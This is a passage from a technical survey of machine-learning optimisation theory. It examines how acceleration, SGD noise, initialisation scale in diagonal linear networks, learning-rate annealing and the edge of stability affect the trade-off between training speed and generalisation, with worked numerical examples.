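However, these results show that momentum does little harm, not that it adds speed without reducing stability. At $m = 0.9$, the heavy-ball theorem allows a learning rate of at most about $0.0025/M$, compared with $0.33/M$ without momentum. Momentum multiplies each gradient's total effect by about ten, but at these limits the total movement per gradient is still about 13 times smaller than without momentum. The guarantee of the best possible risk also requires at least about $n/(1-m)$ steps, or ten epochs at $m = 0.9$.

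### Does acceleration reduce accuracy in least squares?

For least squares, Pagliana and Rosasco (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Accelerated Methods in Hilbert Spaces*, obtained the same trade-off without using stability. They bounded the excess risk by terms of order $1/t + t/n$ for GD and $1/t^2 + t^2/n$ for Nesterov's method and a variant of heavy ball with changing parameters. The first term comes from signal that the model hasn't learned, and the second from the difference between training on $n$ examples and training on unlimited data. The bounds are smallest after order $n^{1/2}$ steps for GD and $n^{1/4}$ steps for the accelerated methods. Both are then of order $1/\sqrt n$, which no method can improve on in the worst case.

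The bounds may differ more on easy targets. GD keeps benefiting as the target lies more strongly in fast directions. The heavy-ball variant stops benefiting (saturates), as ridge regression does, at a level set by one of its parameters. Pagliana and Rosasco proved that saturation in Nesterov's method cannot begin below a certain level, but left open whether it begins at that level.

All these methods use full-batch gradients. In one-pass training, gradient noise adds to the problem, and many researchers believed it would cancel the benefit of acceleration. Dieuleveut, Flammarion and Bach (2016), in *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger Convergence Rates for Least-Squares Regression*, showed that averaging the iterates prevents this when each gradient is the true one plus random error. The excess risk again has a part from the starting point and a part from noise. With $d$ weights, $n$ examples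 and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the noise part is of order $\sigma^2 d/n$ with or without acceleration. Let $\Delta$ be the squared distance from the start to $w^*$ multiplied by the largest eigenvalue. The guarantee for the starting-point part is of order $\Delta/n$ without acceleration and $\Delta/n^2$ with it. With 100 weights, a noise variance of 1, $\Delta = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 examples, the noise part is about 0.01 for both methods, while the starting-point part is about 0.1 without acceleration and 0.00001 with it.

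Jain, Kakade and colleagues (2017) also proved, in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent For Least Squares Regression*, that an accelerated form of SGD reaches the best possible risk sooner than SGD. How much sooner depends on the eigenvalues. Let $\kappa$ be their sum divided by the smallest one. SGD needs about $\kappa$ steps to remove the effect of its starting point, and the accelerated method needs about $\sqrt{d\kappa}$. Ignoring constants, with $d = 100$ and $\kappa = 10{,}000$, that is 10,000 steps compared with 1,000. If all the eigenvalues are equal, $\kappa = d$ and acceleration saves no steps.

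Acceleration can increase the test error when a model has more weights than examples. Li, Deng and colleagues (2023) found in *Risk Bounds of Accelerated SGD for Overparameterized Linear Regression* that the noise part of the accelerated method's risk bound is never smaller than SGD's. The part that comes from unlearned signal falls faster than SGD's in directions that SGD learns slowly, but more slowly in directions that SGD learns quickly.

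For example, suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the eigenvalues are $1/i^2$ and there are 10,000 examples. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 learns the directions with eigenvalues above about $1/1{,}000$, which are the first 31. The accelerated method also has a second, larger learning rate for its momentum. If that rate is 1, the method learns the directions with eigenvalues above about $1/11{,}000$, which are the first 104, and fits the noise in all of them. Li and colleagues conclude that acceleration lowers test error only if the signal lies mostly in slow directions and there is little noise. The same condition explains why fast training helped model B and hurt model A.

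### When the faster algorithm generalises better

In the one-pass example with 100 weights, accelerated SGD had a much lower guaranteed error than plain SGD on the same 10,000 examples. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) studies a case where SGD is faster than GD and also has lower test error. The losses in that paper are convex with bounded slope but may have kinks, so the argument about shared steps fails.

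In this setting, one-pass SGD comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible test loss after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. For some of these problems, GD with learning rate $\eta$ has an excess risk after $T$ steps of at least order

$$\min\left\{\eta\sqrt T + \frac{1}{\eta T},\; 1\right\}.$$

The best learning rate, $T^{-3/4}$, makes this $T^{-1/4}$, so GD needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, SGD takes 100 steps and GD takes 10,000. Each GD step also uses all 100 training examples, so GD computes a million example gradients while SGD computes 100. Penalising large weights doesn't change the order of the number of steps.

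If GD stops after 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, it reaches a low training loss but can have an excess risk of order 1. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 10,000 steps, the excess risk is of order 0.1. The learning rates sum to 10 in both runs, so the bound of Hardt and colleagues would be the same for both if the losses were smooth, but when the losses have kinks, the slower run generalises far better. Slower training therefore benefits the same model, although SGD gets the same benefit with far less computation.

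GD does badly because small differences in the data can send it in many new directions. Suppose the loss on most examples is the largest weight, or zero if no weight is positive. If all the weights start at zero, GD moves only if the data include one rare example that pushes them all slightly above zero. It then lowers the largest weight by $\eta$, then the next largest, and so on, one per step. After $T$ steps it has moved a distance of $\eta\sqrt T$, which is 1 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps.

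This instability is harmless by itself, because all the end points have nearly the same test loss. To turn it into overfitting, Amir and colleagues combined it with a loss in which some weights, by chance, add nothing to the loss on any training example but do add to it on new examples. They arranged for GD to move along those weights. The construction needs more than $T\cdot 2^{n+5}$ weights for enough of these to occur by chance, or about $4\times10^{33}$ for 100 steps and 100 examples. No real model is that large, so the result doesn't show that GD overfits in practice.

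SGD is also unstable on the loss with the largest weight, but it doesn't overfit. Its guarantee comes from using a fresh example at every step, not from stability. So a proof that a fast method is unstable doesn't by itself show that its test error is high.

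## When does slower training lead to a better solution?

In least squares, gradient descent started from zero always moves toward the same solution, so slower training only changes how close it gets before it stops. In some other models, how training proceeds also determines which of the many perfect fits to the training data it reaches. Theorists have derived a trade-off between speed and generalisation in a few of these models, all of which are linear in their inputs. There, slower training lowers test error only if the true coefficients are sparse (mostly zero), and the effect depends on what makes training slow.

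### Two weights for each coefficient

A diagonal linear network predicts $x\cdot\beta$, just as linear regression does, but training adjusts two weights for each coefficient:

$$\beta_i = u_i v_i.$$

The model can express the same functions as linear regression. However, the gradient for $u_i$ is proportional to $v_i$ and vice versa, so a coefficient whose weights are both near zero barely changes, as in the earlier example with squared weights.

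Where training ends therefore depends on the scale of the starting weights, $\alpha$. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies gradient flow, which is GD with infinitesimally small steps, starting with every coefficient at zero (for example $u_i = \sqrt2\,\alpha$ and $v_i = 0$). It proves that when $\alpha$ is large, training ends where ordinary linear regression does, at the perfect fit with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squared coefficients). As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the end point moves to the perfect fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values), which tends to be sparse.

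Take the earlier example of a single observation with inputs $x = (1, 2)$, but with output $y = 2$, so every pair with $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$ fits perfectly. The fit with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm is (0.4, 0.8), and the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is (0, 1). Let $e = 2-\beta_1-2\beta_2$ be the remaining error and let the loss be $e^2/2$. If all four weights start at a small $\alpha$, gradient flow gives

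$$\frac{d\beta_1}{dt} = 2e\,\beta_1, \qquad \frac{d\beta_2}{dt} = 4e\,\beta_2.$$

Each coefficient grows in proportion to its own size, and the second grows twice as fast because its input is twice as large, so $\beta_2 = \beta_1^2/\alpha^2$ throughout the run. When $\beta_2$ is close to 1, $\beta_1$ is only about $\alpha$.

Early on, $e$ is about 2, so $\beta_2$ grows like $\alpha^2 \exp(8t)$. This estimate reaches 1 at time $\ln(1/\alpha)/4$, when the actual coefficient is about halfway to 1. The table also gives the excess risk (in mean squared error) for two possible sets of true coefficients, assuming new inputs are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1.

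| $\alpha$ | Time to learn $\beta_2$ | Final coefficients | Excess risk if the truth is (0, 1) | Excess risk if the truth is (0.4, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | (0.098, 0.951) | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| 0.01 | 1.15 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.0001 | 0.190 |
| 0.001 | 1.73 | (0.001, 0.9995) | 0.000001 | 0.199 |

Training takes longer from a smaller initialisation. The resulting model is better if the true parameters are sparse, but worse if they are (0.4, 0.8). The training data are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the training curve which one applies.

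Training from a large start reaches (0.4, 0.8) quickly, provided that the coefficients start at zero. (If all four weights start at a large $\alpha$, the initial output is large and the run ends near (2, 0) instead.) With $\alpha = 10$, the error falls by 99% in a time of 0.0046, compared with about 2.3 for $\alpha = 0.001$. But time in gradient flow corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and GD needs a small learning rate when the start is large. If each run uses a quarter of the largest rate that is stable at its solution, the large start needs 7 steps and the small one about 40. The large start is therefore about 500 times faster in gradient flow, but only about five or six times faster in GD.

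### How small must the start be?

Sparse regression shows how much a small initialisation can help. If 5 of 10,000 coefficients are nonzero, then according to Woodworth and colleagues, the smallest-$\ell_1$ fit needs of the order of $5\ln(10{,}000)$, or about 46, examples to generalise well, while the smallest-$\ell_2$ fit needs of the order of 10,000.

Woodworth and colleagues describe this as a tension between generalisation and optimisation. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is not at a minimum, so a run that starts closer to it takes longer to escape. They suggest using the largest initialisation scale $\alpha$ that still generalises. In their simulations, that value was extremely small when there were barely enough examples for the $\ell_1$ fit, but a few more examples allowed a much larger one.

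With two weights per coefficient, the guarantee of coming close to the smallest $\ell_1$ norm requires an exponentially small initial scale $\alpha$. For 100 coefficients, a smallest $\ell_1$ norm of 1 and a tolerance of 10%, this means $\alpha$ below $e^{-1000}$, which is too small for standard computer arithmetic. With three weights per coefficient, a polynomially small $\alpha$ is enough.

But deeper networks also take longer to leave the saddle. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with three weights per coefficient, the time before the first coefficient grows is proportional to $1/\alpha$, not to $\ln(1/\alpha)$. In the example above, this time would be about $1/(4\alpha)$, or 2.5 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 250 for $\alpha = 0.001$. To end with about 0.001 in the first coefficient, a network with two weights per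 coefficient needs $\alpha = 0.001$ and a time of 1.7, while one with three needs $\alpha = 0.05$ and a time of 5.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that deeper networks don't always approach the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. As the starting values shrink towards zero, the solution approaches the minimum of a weighted $\ell_1$ norm, and the weighting depends on how the starting values compare across coefficients. Suppose each coefficient is a product of three weights, and those of the first coefficient start three times as large as those of the second. The first coefficient then grows first, because its larger starting weights more than make up for its smaller input, and training ends at (2, 0). If the true coefficients are (0, 1), a very slow run from tiny starting values ends at a sparse solution that uses the wrong input.

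### SGD behaves like GD from a smaller start

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, found a second way in which slow training leads to sparse solutions. They write each coefficient in the equivalent form $\beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2$, with both weights starting at $\alpha$. When SGD with learning rate $\eta$ uses an example with error $e$ and input $x_i$, it multiplies $w_{+,i}$ by $1+\eta e x_i$ and $w_{-,i}$ by $1-\eta e x_i$. The product of the two weights therefore changes by the factor

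$$(1+\eta e x_i)(1-\eta e x_i) = 1-\eta^2e^2x_i^2.$$

If $\eta e x_i$ is 0.1, one weight rises by 10%, the other falls by 10%, and their product falls by 1%. Gradient flow keeps this product at $\alpha^2$ throughout training, and the product determines how strongly the final solution favours sparsity. SGD reduces the product a little at every step, so it ends roughly where gradient flow would have ended with smaller initial weights.

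Pesme and colleagues proved this for a continuous-time model of SGD, assuming that some setting of the coefficients fits the training data exactly. With high probability, their model of SGD ends where gradient flow would end from the starting scale

$$\alpha_{\infty,i} = \alpha\,\exp\!\left(-2\eta\,h_i\int_0^\infty L(t)\,dt\right).$$

Here $h_i$ is the mean square of input $i$ and $L(t)$ is a quarter of the mean squared training error at time $t$. The integral is the area under the training curve. When the loss falls more slowly, this area is larger, which makes the effective start smaller and the solution sparser.

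Lowering the learning rate slows training but weakens the effect, because the learning rate multiplies the integral. For small $\alpha$, Pesme and colleagues bounded the integral from above and below by multiples of $\|\beta\|_1\ln(\|\beta\|_1/\alpha^2)$, where $\|\beta\|_1$ is the smallest $\ell_1$ norm of any perfect fit. The learning rate does not appear in these bounds. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.1$, $h_i = 1$ and the integral is 10 at two different learning rates. With a rate of 0.1, the effective start is 0.0135. With a rate of 0.01, the run takes about ten times as many steps, but the effective start only falls to 0.082. A noisier run at the same learning rate does strengthen the effect.

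Pesme and colleagues ran experiments with 40 examples, 100 coefficients of which 5 were nonzero, and outputs without noise. SGD ended with a lower validation loss than GD for a range of starting scales. Of two SGD runs from the same start, the one with the larger area under its training curve generalised better. When they computed $\alpha_\infty$ from an SGD run and restarted GD from that scale, GD ended at nearly the same solution as SGD. The validation losses of SGD and GD fell at about the same rate per step, but each SGD step used only one of the 40 examples, so SGD reached its better solution in less computing time.

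Pesme and colleagues then slowed training deliberately by adding random noise to the labels. This adds the noise level to $L(t)$ in the formula, which shrinks the effective start further. The label noise improved the final solutions, but too much of it makes the validation loss fall later or stops the run from converging.

### How fast does the loss fall at the end?

The saddle point explains a delay at the start of training. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculated what happens later under gradient flow on large problems with random inputs, in which the numbers of examples and coefficients grow in a fixed ratio. If there are fewer examples than coefficients and no penalty on the weights, the training loss approaches its minimum like $e^{-2\gamma t}$, where $\gamma$ rises with $\alpha$. Smaller initial weights therefore make the loss fall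 more slowly even after the run has left the saddle point, but they also give a lower test error if the target is sparse.

Training finishes slowly because the network corrects a training error at a speed proportional to $u_i^2+v_i^2$ for the coefficients that can correct it. At a sparse solution most of these sums are tiny, so an error that only small coefficients can correct shrinks slowly. The two-coefficient example doesn't show this because it has only one observation, which one large coefficient is enough to fit. The error in that example shrinks like $e^{-8t}$ at the end of the run for any small $\alpha$, so the whole delay comes at the start.

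The trade-off disappears in two cases that Nishiyama and Imaizumi also analysed:

- If there are more examples than coefficients, only one setting of the coefficients minimises the training loss. A smaller start then ends at the same solution as a larger one.
- If the loss includes a penalty on the squared weights, training ends at the solution of $\ell_1$-penalised regression whatever the start. The loss then approaches its minimum more slowly than any exponential, and they found no consistent relationship between that speed and $\alpha$. When the penalty is weak, however, the run behaves for a long time as if there were none.

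With a penalty, a network that starts from a large initialisation can also reach a good solution, but slowly. It first fits the data quickly with a dense solution that generalises badly, then moves abruptly to a sparse one after a time of about $2\ln(\alpha)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Researchers call such late improvement grokking. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the move comes at a time of about 460. With $\alpha = 0.1$, in a simplified version of the problem with unlimited data, the network learns a coefficient of size 1 at a time of about 5. More training does help the run from the large initialisation, since its test error falls long after its training error, but the run from the small initialisation reaches a good solution about a hundred times sooner.

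The derivation uses methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, although Nishiyama and Imaizumi proved that their equations describe a closely related model with truncated weights. Simulations with 500 coefficients, a tenth of them nonzero, matched the predictions. On gene-expression data, with 100 examples and 200 features, the measured rates differed from the predicted ones but still rose with $\alpha$. Nishiyama and Imaizumi summarise the pattern in these networks as "better solutions are harder to find", though whether the solutions are better depends on the target being sparse, as it was in their simulations.

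The trade-off also disappears when SGD never reuses an example. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) analysed one-pass SGD with a constant learning rate, random Gaussian inputs and noiseless outputs. They derived an equation that tracks SGD accurately in high dimensions. They also proved that, if all weights start at 1 and the learning rate is below a fixed threshold, the test loss falls to zero exponentially fast with high probability. A stream of fresh examples determines the true coefficients, so training speed cannot affect which perfect fit SGD finds.

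### Slower training and flatter solutions

GD with steps of ordinary size also reduces the product of $w_{+,i}$ and $w_{-,i}$, though by less than SGD, because averaging over examples makes each gradient smaller. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, worked out the consequences for a network with one input and one output. Its slope is $a\cdot b = \sum_i a_ib_i$, where $a$ and $b$ are lists of weights, and the loss is half the squared error $\varepsilon = a\cdot b-\Phi$ for a target slope $\Phi$. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance between the two weights of each hidden unit, $Q_i = a_i^2-b_i^2$, while every step of GD multiplies it by $1-\eta^2\varepsilon^2$.

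A slow run has a large error for more steps, so it removes more of the imbalance. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting error of 1, the imbalance falls by about 5% if the error shrinks by 10% per step, and by about 40% if the error shrinks by 1% per step. Less imbalance also slows convergence, because the imbalance keeps the weights away from the saddle point at zero.

Beneventano and Woodworth call this a trade-off between convergence speed and implicit regularisation. Slower runs reach solutions with smaller weights and lower sharpness, but these solutions don't generalise better, because every solution has the slope $\Phi$ and makes the same predictions. Beneventano and Woodworth acknowledge this and suggest that the flatter solutions could matter in more complex networks, a possibility their theorem does not address.

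### Larger steps help SGD and can hurt GD

The formula of Pesme and colleagues describes SGD with small steps. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to steps of finite size, for both SGD and GD. For each coefficient, it defines the gain as the sum of $-\ln|1-\eta^2g^2|$ over the run, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient with respect to that coefficient at each step. A large gain means a small effective start. The total gain grows with the learning rate and shrinks as the batch size grows. At a given learning rate, it is larger when the loss falls more slowly.

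If the gain is similar for all coefficients, training moves towards the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. If the gain is larger for some coefficients, training minimises a weighted $\ell_1$ norm that gives those coefficients larger weights. In the example with $\beta_1+2\beta_2=2$, the sparse fit (0, 1) has an $\ell_1$ norm of 1 and (2, 0) has one of 2. If the second coefficient's weight were more than twice the first's, (2, 0) would have the smallest weighted norm.

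SGD spreads the gain fairly evenly across the coefficients, while GD concentrates it on the ones that should be learned. In a problem with 20 training examples and 30 uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, three inputs might have a true coefficient of 1 and the rest 0. At the first step, the squared gradient from a single example then averages 5 for the three relevant coefficients and 3 for the others. The squared full-batch gradient averages about 1.2 for the relevant coefficients and 0.15 for the others, because averaging over the examples cancels most of the gradient for the irrelevant inputs. GD therefore penalises the coefficients it should learn more than the others.

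In Even and colleagues' simulations of this problem, a larger learning rate improved SGD's test loss and worsened GD's. Both effects were strongest just below the rate at which training diverges. Near that rate, the weights bounce around, the loss can fall arbitrarily slowly and the gain becomes very large. Slow training of this kind therefore leads to a better solution with SGD but a worse one with GD.

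GD's difficulty also has a geometric explanation. As in least squares, GD can settle at a solution only if the sharpness there is below $2/\eta$. In the two-coefficient example, the lowest possible sharpness at a perfect fit with no negative coefficients is $4+4\beta_2$, which is 8 for the sparse fit (0, 1) and 4 for (2, 0). The sparse fit has the smallest $\ell_1$ norm of these fits but is the sharpest, and the flattest has twice its norm. A learning rate of 0.3 rules out any sharpness above 6.7, so GD can't settle at (0, 1), however long it trains, and has to end at a fit with $\beta_2$ below 0.67. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, found in experiments that raising the learning rate moves the trained model from a low norm towards low sharpness. They proved that on a simple regression task with diagonal linear networks, neither property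 alone gives the lowest test error.

Large steps do not always prevent GD from finding sparse solutions, though. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, point to a second quantity, which Even and colleagues had shown to be negligible for moderate steps. It is the sum over the run of

$$\ln\left|\frac{1+\eta g}{1-\eta g}\right| - 2\eta g.$$

Sanyal and colleagues call it the drift. Unlike the gain, it has the same sign as the gradient, and it can reduce the penalty on a coefficient if the gradient keeps pushing that coefficient in the same direction. When $\eta g$ is −0.1, one step adds 0.01 to the gain and only −0.0007 to the drift. When it is −0.9, the step adds 1.7 to the gain and −1.1 to the drift, so the two are comparable in size.

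When the weights oscillate, successive gradients have opposite signs, so their contributions to the drift cancel while the gain continues to grow. Sanyal and colleagues demonstrated this on a problem with two observations and three coefficients, which has a sparse solution and a flatter, dense one. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.3 converged without oscillating and ended close to the sparse solution. With a rate of 0.4, it oscillated and ended at a denser solution.

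Sanyal and colleagues also designed a modified form of GD that gives the smallest gain to the coefficients with the largest gradients, the reverse of what ordinary GD does. They tested it on 48 noiseless examples with 768 coefficients, of which 4 were nonzero. At a learning rate of 0.1, the modified method converged more slowly than GD and SGD but recovered the true coefficients much more accurately. However, they had designed the method to favour sparse coefficients, and the true coefficients in this test were sparse.

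## Does a larger learning rate trade early speed for better test error?

Practitioners often start SGD on a deep network with a large learning rate and reduce it later, which they call annealing. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with initial rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The run that started at 0.01 had higher training and validation accuracy until the first reduction at epoch 60. After that, the run that started at 0.1 had higher validation accuracy.

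The noise floor explains why the loss stalls and then drops when the learning rate falls, but not why the run ends with a lower test error than one that used the small rate from the start.

### Learning patterns in a different order

Li and colleagues argue that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns patterns. They constructed data in which an example can contain a noisy pattern, a clean pattern or both. A straight boundary separates the two classes of the noisy pattern, but finding it takes many examples. The clean pattern consists of three nearly identical directions. The middle one belongs to one class and the outer two to the other, so only a non-linear model can fit the pattern, but it needs only a few examples to do so.

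Suppose 20% of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the clean one, and 60% both. With a large learning rate, noise in the updates keeps changing which hidden units are active. Fitting the clean pattern requires a precise arrangement of units, so at first the network learns only the noisy pattern, from the 80% of examples that contain it. Its predictions on the clean-only examples are no better than chance, with a logistic loss of about 0.69 each, so the average loss stalls at about 0.14. When the learning rate falls, the network learns the clean pattern as well.

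With a small rate, the network learns the clean pattern first. It then classifies the mixed examples confidently, so their gradients almost vanish. It has to learn the noisy pattern from the remaining 20% of examples, which are too few.

Li and colleagues proved that starting with a large learning rate and then annealing it can give a lower test error than using a small rate throughout. Their proof covers a two-layer network trained by gradient descent with added Gaussian noise and a penalty on large weights. Suppose a fraction $p \approx \kappa^2/2$ of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, where $\kappa = \sqrt{d/N}$, $d$ is the dimension of that pattern and $N$ is the number of examples. The annealed run has a test error of at most order $p\kappa$, up to a logarithm, while the small-rate run has a test error of at least order $p$. With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 examples, about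 500 examples contain only the noisy pattern. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bounds are then 0.05% for the annealed run and 0.5% for the small-rate run.

The theorem gives only upper limits on the number of steps, so it doesn't establish that the run with better test error takes longer. In high dimensions, the limit for the annealed run is lower.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on real images by adding a small, easily memorised patch to CIFAR-10 pictures. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch and 64% had both. The network trained with a small learning rate learned the patch almost immediately, while the large-rate network did not learn it until annealing. On images without a patch, the small-rate network reached 70% accuracy, compared with about 83% for a small-rate network trained on the ordinary data set. The experiment shows that the learning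 rate can change the order in which a network learns patterns, but the patch was designed to produce this effect.

### The same effect in linear regression

Li and colleagues considered non-convexity crucial because a strongly convex problem has only one minimum. *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* (Nakkiran, 2020) shows that annealing can also improve generalisation in a convex regression with two weights. Early stopping is enough to produce the effect there, because many settings of the weights have the same small training loss.

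In his example, each input is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the output is the true weight for that input, without noise. With three training examples, there is a 3/4 chance that two share one input and the third has the other. Suppose the first input appears twice, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the errors in the two weights. The losses are

$$\text{training: } \tfrac23\delta_1^2+\tfrac13\delta_2^2, \qquad \text{test: } \tfrac12\delta_1^2+\tfrac12\delta_2^2.$$

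If training stops at a training loss of $\varepsilon$, the test loss is $0.75\varepsilon$ when all the error is in the first weight and $1.5\varepsilon$ when it is all in the second. A small learning rate reduces the error in the first weight twice as fast as the error in the second, so most of the remaining error is in the second weight and the test loss is close to $1.5\varepsilon$.

Nakkiran's large rate is 1.5. If both true weights are 1 and training starts from zero, the first step moves the second weight to exactly 1 and the first weight to 2. After that, the first weight alternates between 0 and 2, and the training loss stays at 0.67 until the rate falls. The table shows the results of stopping as soon as the training loss is below 0.01.

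| Learning rate | Steps | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 26 | 0.0096 | 0.0141 |
| 1.5 for 1 step, then 0.1 | 16 | 0.0091 | 0.0068 |
| 1.5 for 20 steps, then 0.1 | 35 | 0.0091 | 0.0068 |
| 1 throughout | 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

The large rate halves the test loss, but the gain comes entirely from one large step, and the long plateau in the third row adds nothing. The run that switches after that step is faster and better than the small-rate run. A constant rate of 1, which reduces the training loss fastest, beats all the others within three steps. The advantage of the large rate also depends on stopping early, since every schedule that converges ends at the true weights. Nakkiran argues that early stopping is realistic because networks trained with cross-entropy never reach the minimum of their loss.

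Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2022), in *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods*, extended the analysis to quadratic losses in any number of dimensions. If the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the training loss are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_n$, a rate below $2/(\sigma_1+\sigma_n)$ leaves most of the remaining error in the slowest direction. A rate between that value and the stability limit $2/\sigma_1$ leaves it in the fastest direction, where the weights bounce back and forth. Let $\kappa_T$ and $\kappa_U$ be the condition numbers (largest eigenvalue divided by smallest) of the training and test losses. When both runs stop at the same suitably small training loss,

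$$\text{excess risk (large rate)} \;\le\; 34\,\frac{\kappa_U}{\kappa_T}\times\text{excess risk (small rate)}.$$

The bound is informative only if $\kappa_T$ is more than 34 times $\kappa_U$. Beugnot and colleagues show that such a mismatch can occur in classification even if training and test data come from the same distribution. When a margin separates the classes, the classification error depends on the plain distance between the model and the best one, so all directions count equally and $\kappa_U$ is 1. Errors in slow directions barely affect the squared error used in training.

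A larger learning rate can converge more slowly. Suppose the training loss is half the sum of the squared errors in two directions, weighted by eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the initial error is 1 in each direction. Gradient descent reaches a loss of 0.0001 in 195 steps at a rate of 1 and in 424 steps at a rate of 1.99. When each run reaches that loss, the squared distance to the best model is about 100 times smaller at the larger rate. But the run at a rate of 1 gets equally close if it also takes 424 steps, so in this example the larger rate does better only because the stopping rule makes it train longer.

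### The edge of stability

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) argue in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that convex examples can't fully explain the effect, because a network has many zero-loss solutions that generalise differently. The learning rate can affect which one training reaches.

A larger learning rate trades early speed for better test error partly through sharpness, because GD can't settle where the sharpness is above $2/\eta$. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that when networks are trained with full-batch GD, the sharpness rises until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then stays at or just above it. In this regime, which they named the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down between steps but falls over longer periods. When they cut the rate from 0.01 to 0.0067 mid-run,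 the sharpness immediately began rising from 200 towards the new limit of 300.

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proved that GD can converge from just above the limit in a model whose output is a product $xy$ of two weights. At a minimum, the sharpness is proportional to $x^2+y^2$. A run that starts slightly above the limit bounces between the two sides of the valley, so the slopes $g_t$ and $g_{t+1}$ of the loss with respect to the output have opposite signs at successive steps. Over two steps, $x^2+y^2$ changes by a factor of about

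$$1+2\eta^2 g_t\,g_{t+1},$$

which is less than 1. With a rate of 0.1 and slopes of 1 and −1, it falls by 2%. The sharpness drifts down until it is just below $2/\eta$, and the run then converges. The proof needs a condition on the higher derivatives of the loss, which binary cross-entropy meets.

With full-batch GD, the larger rate doesn't slow early training. Until the sharpness reaches its limit, GD roughly follows the path of gradient flow, and a larger rate covers that path in fewer steps. In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, training took 3,700 steps at a rate small enough to avoid the edge of stability and 1,000 at a larger one. Avoiding the edge is impractical for standard networks. For a VGG-type network on CIFAR-10, gradient flow raised the sharpness from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so training would stay stable throughout only at a rate below 0.0009.

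### Does the limit on sharpness lower test error?

Cohen and colleagues did not claim that sharpness affects generalisation. Matveev and colleagues tested whether it does by training networks to the same loss at many learning rates. As the learning rate rose, the trained networks began to shift from small weights to low sharpness only above a critical rate, which is 2 divided by the highest sharpness on the gradient-flow path. On 5,000 MNIST images with squared error, the test loss was lowest at an intermediate rate. On CIFAR-10, this pattern was weaker with cross-entropy and absent with squared error. The smallest weights did not give the lowest test error in any setting.

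A small example shows how an intermediate rate can be best. As in Matveev and colleagues' toy model, each coefficient is the square of one weight, there is one training example, and all the true coefficients are 1. If the inputs are (1, 2) and the output is 3, every fit satisfies $\beta_1+2\beta_2=3$ and has a sharpness of $12+8\beta_2$. Suppose that GD starts from small weights and ends at the fit with the smallest norm that the sharpness limit allows:

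| Learning rate | Sharpness limit | Coefficients | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | (0, 1.5) | 1.25 |
| 0.09 | 22.2 | (0.44, 1.28) | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 20 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 0.125 | 16 | (2, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| 0.14 | 14.3 | (2.43, 0.29) | 2.55 |

Actual GD can diverge even at learning rates for which a flat enough fit exists. The best rate also depends on the target. If the true coefficients were (0, 1.5), the smallest rate would be best.

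How well a limit on sharpness prevents overfitting also depends on the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, studied all two-layer networks whose sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. The limit acts like a penalty on each hidden unit that scales with, among other things, the square of the fraction of examples that activate the unit, so a unit that responds to a single example is barely penalised. When the examples lie on a sphere, a hyperplane can separate any one of them from all the others, and Liang and colleagues constructed networks that memorise such data while staying within the limit. If the data instead lie in a few $m$-dimensional balls, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, up to logarithms, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. That rate is slow even for $m=2$, where going from 10,000 to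 a million examples only reduces $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$ from about 0.32 to 0.18.

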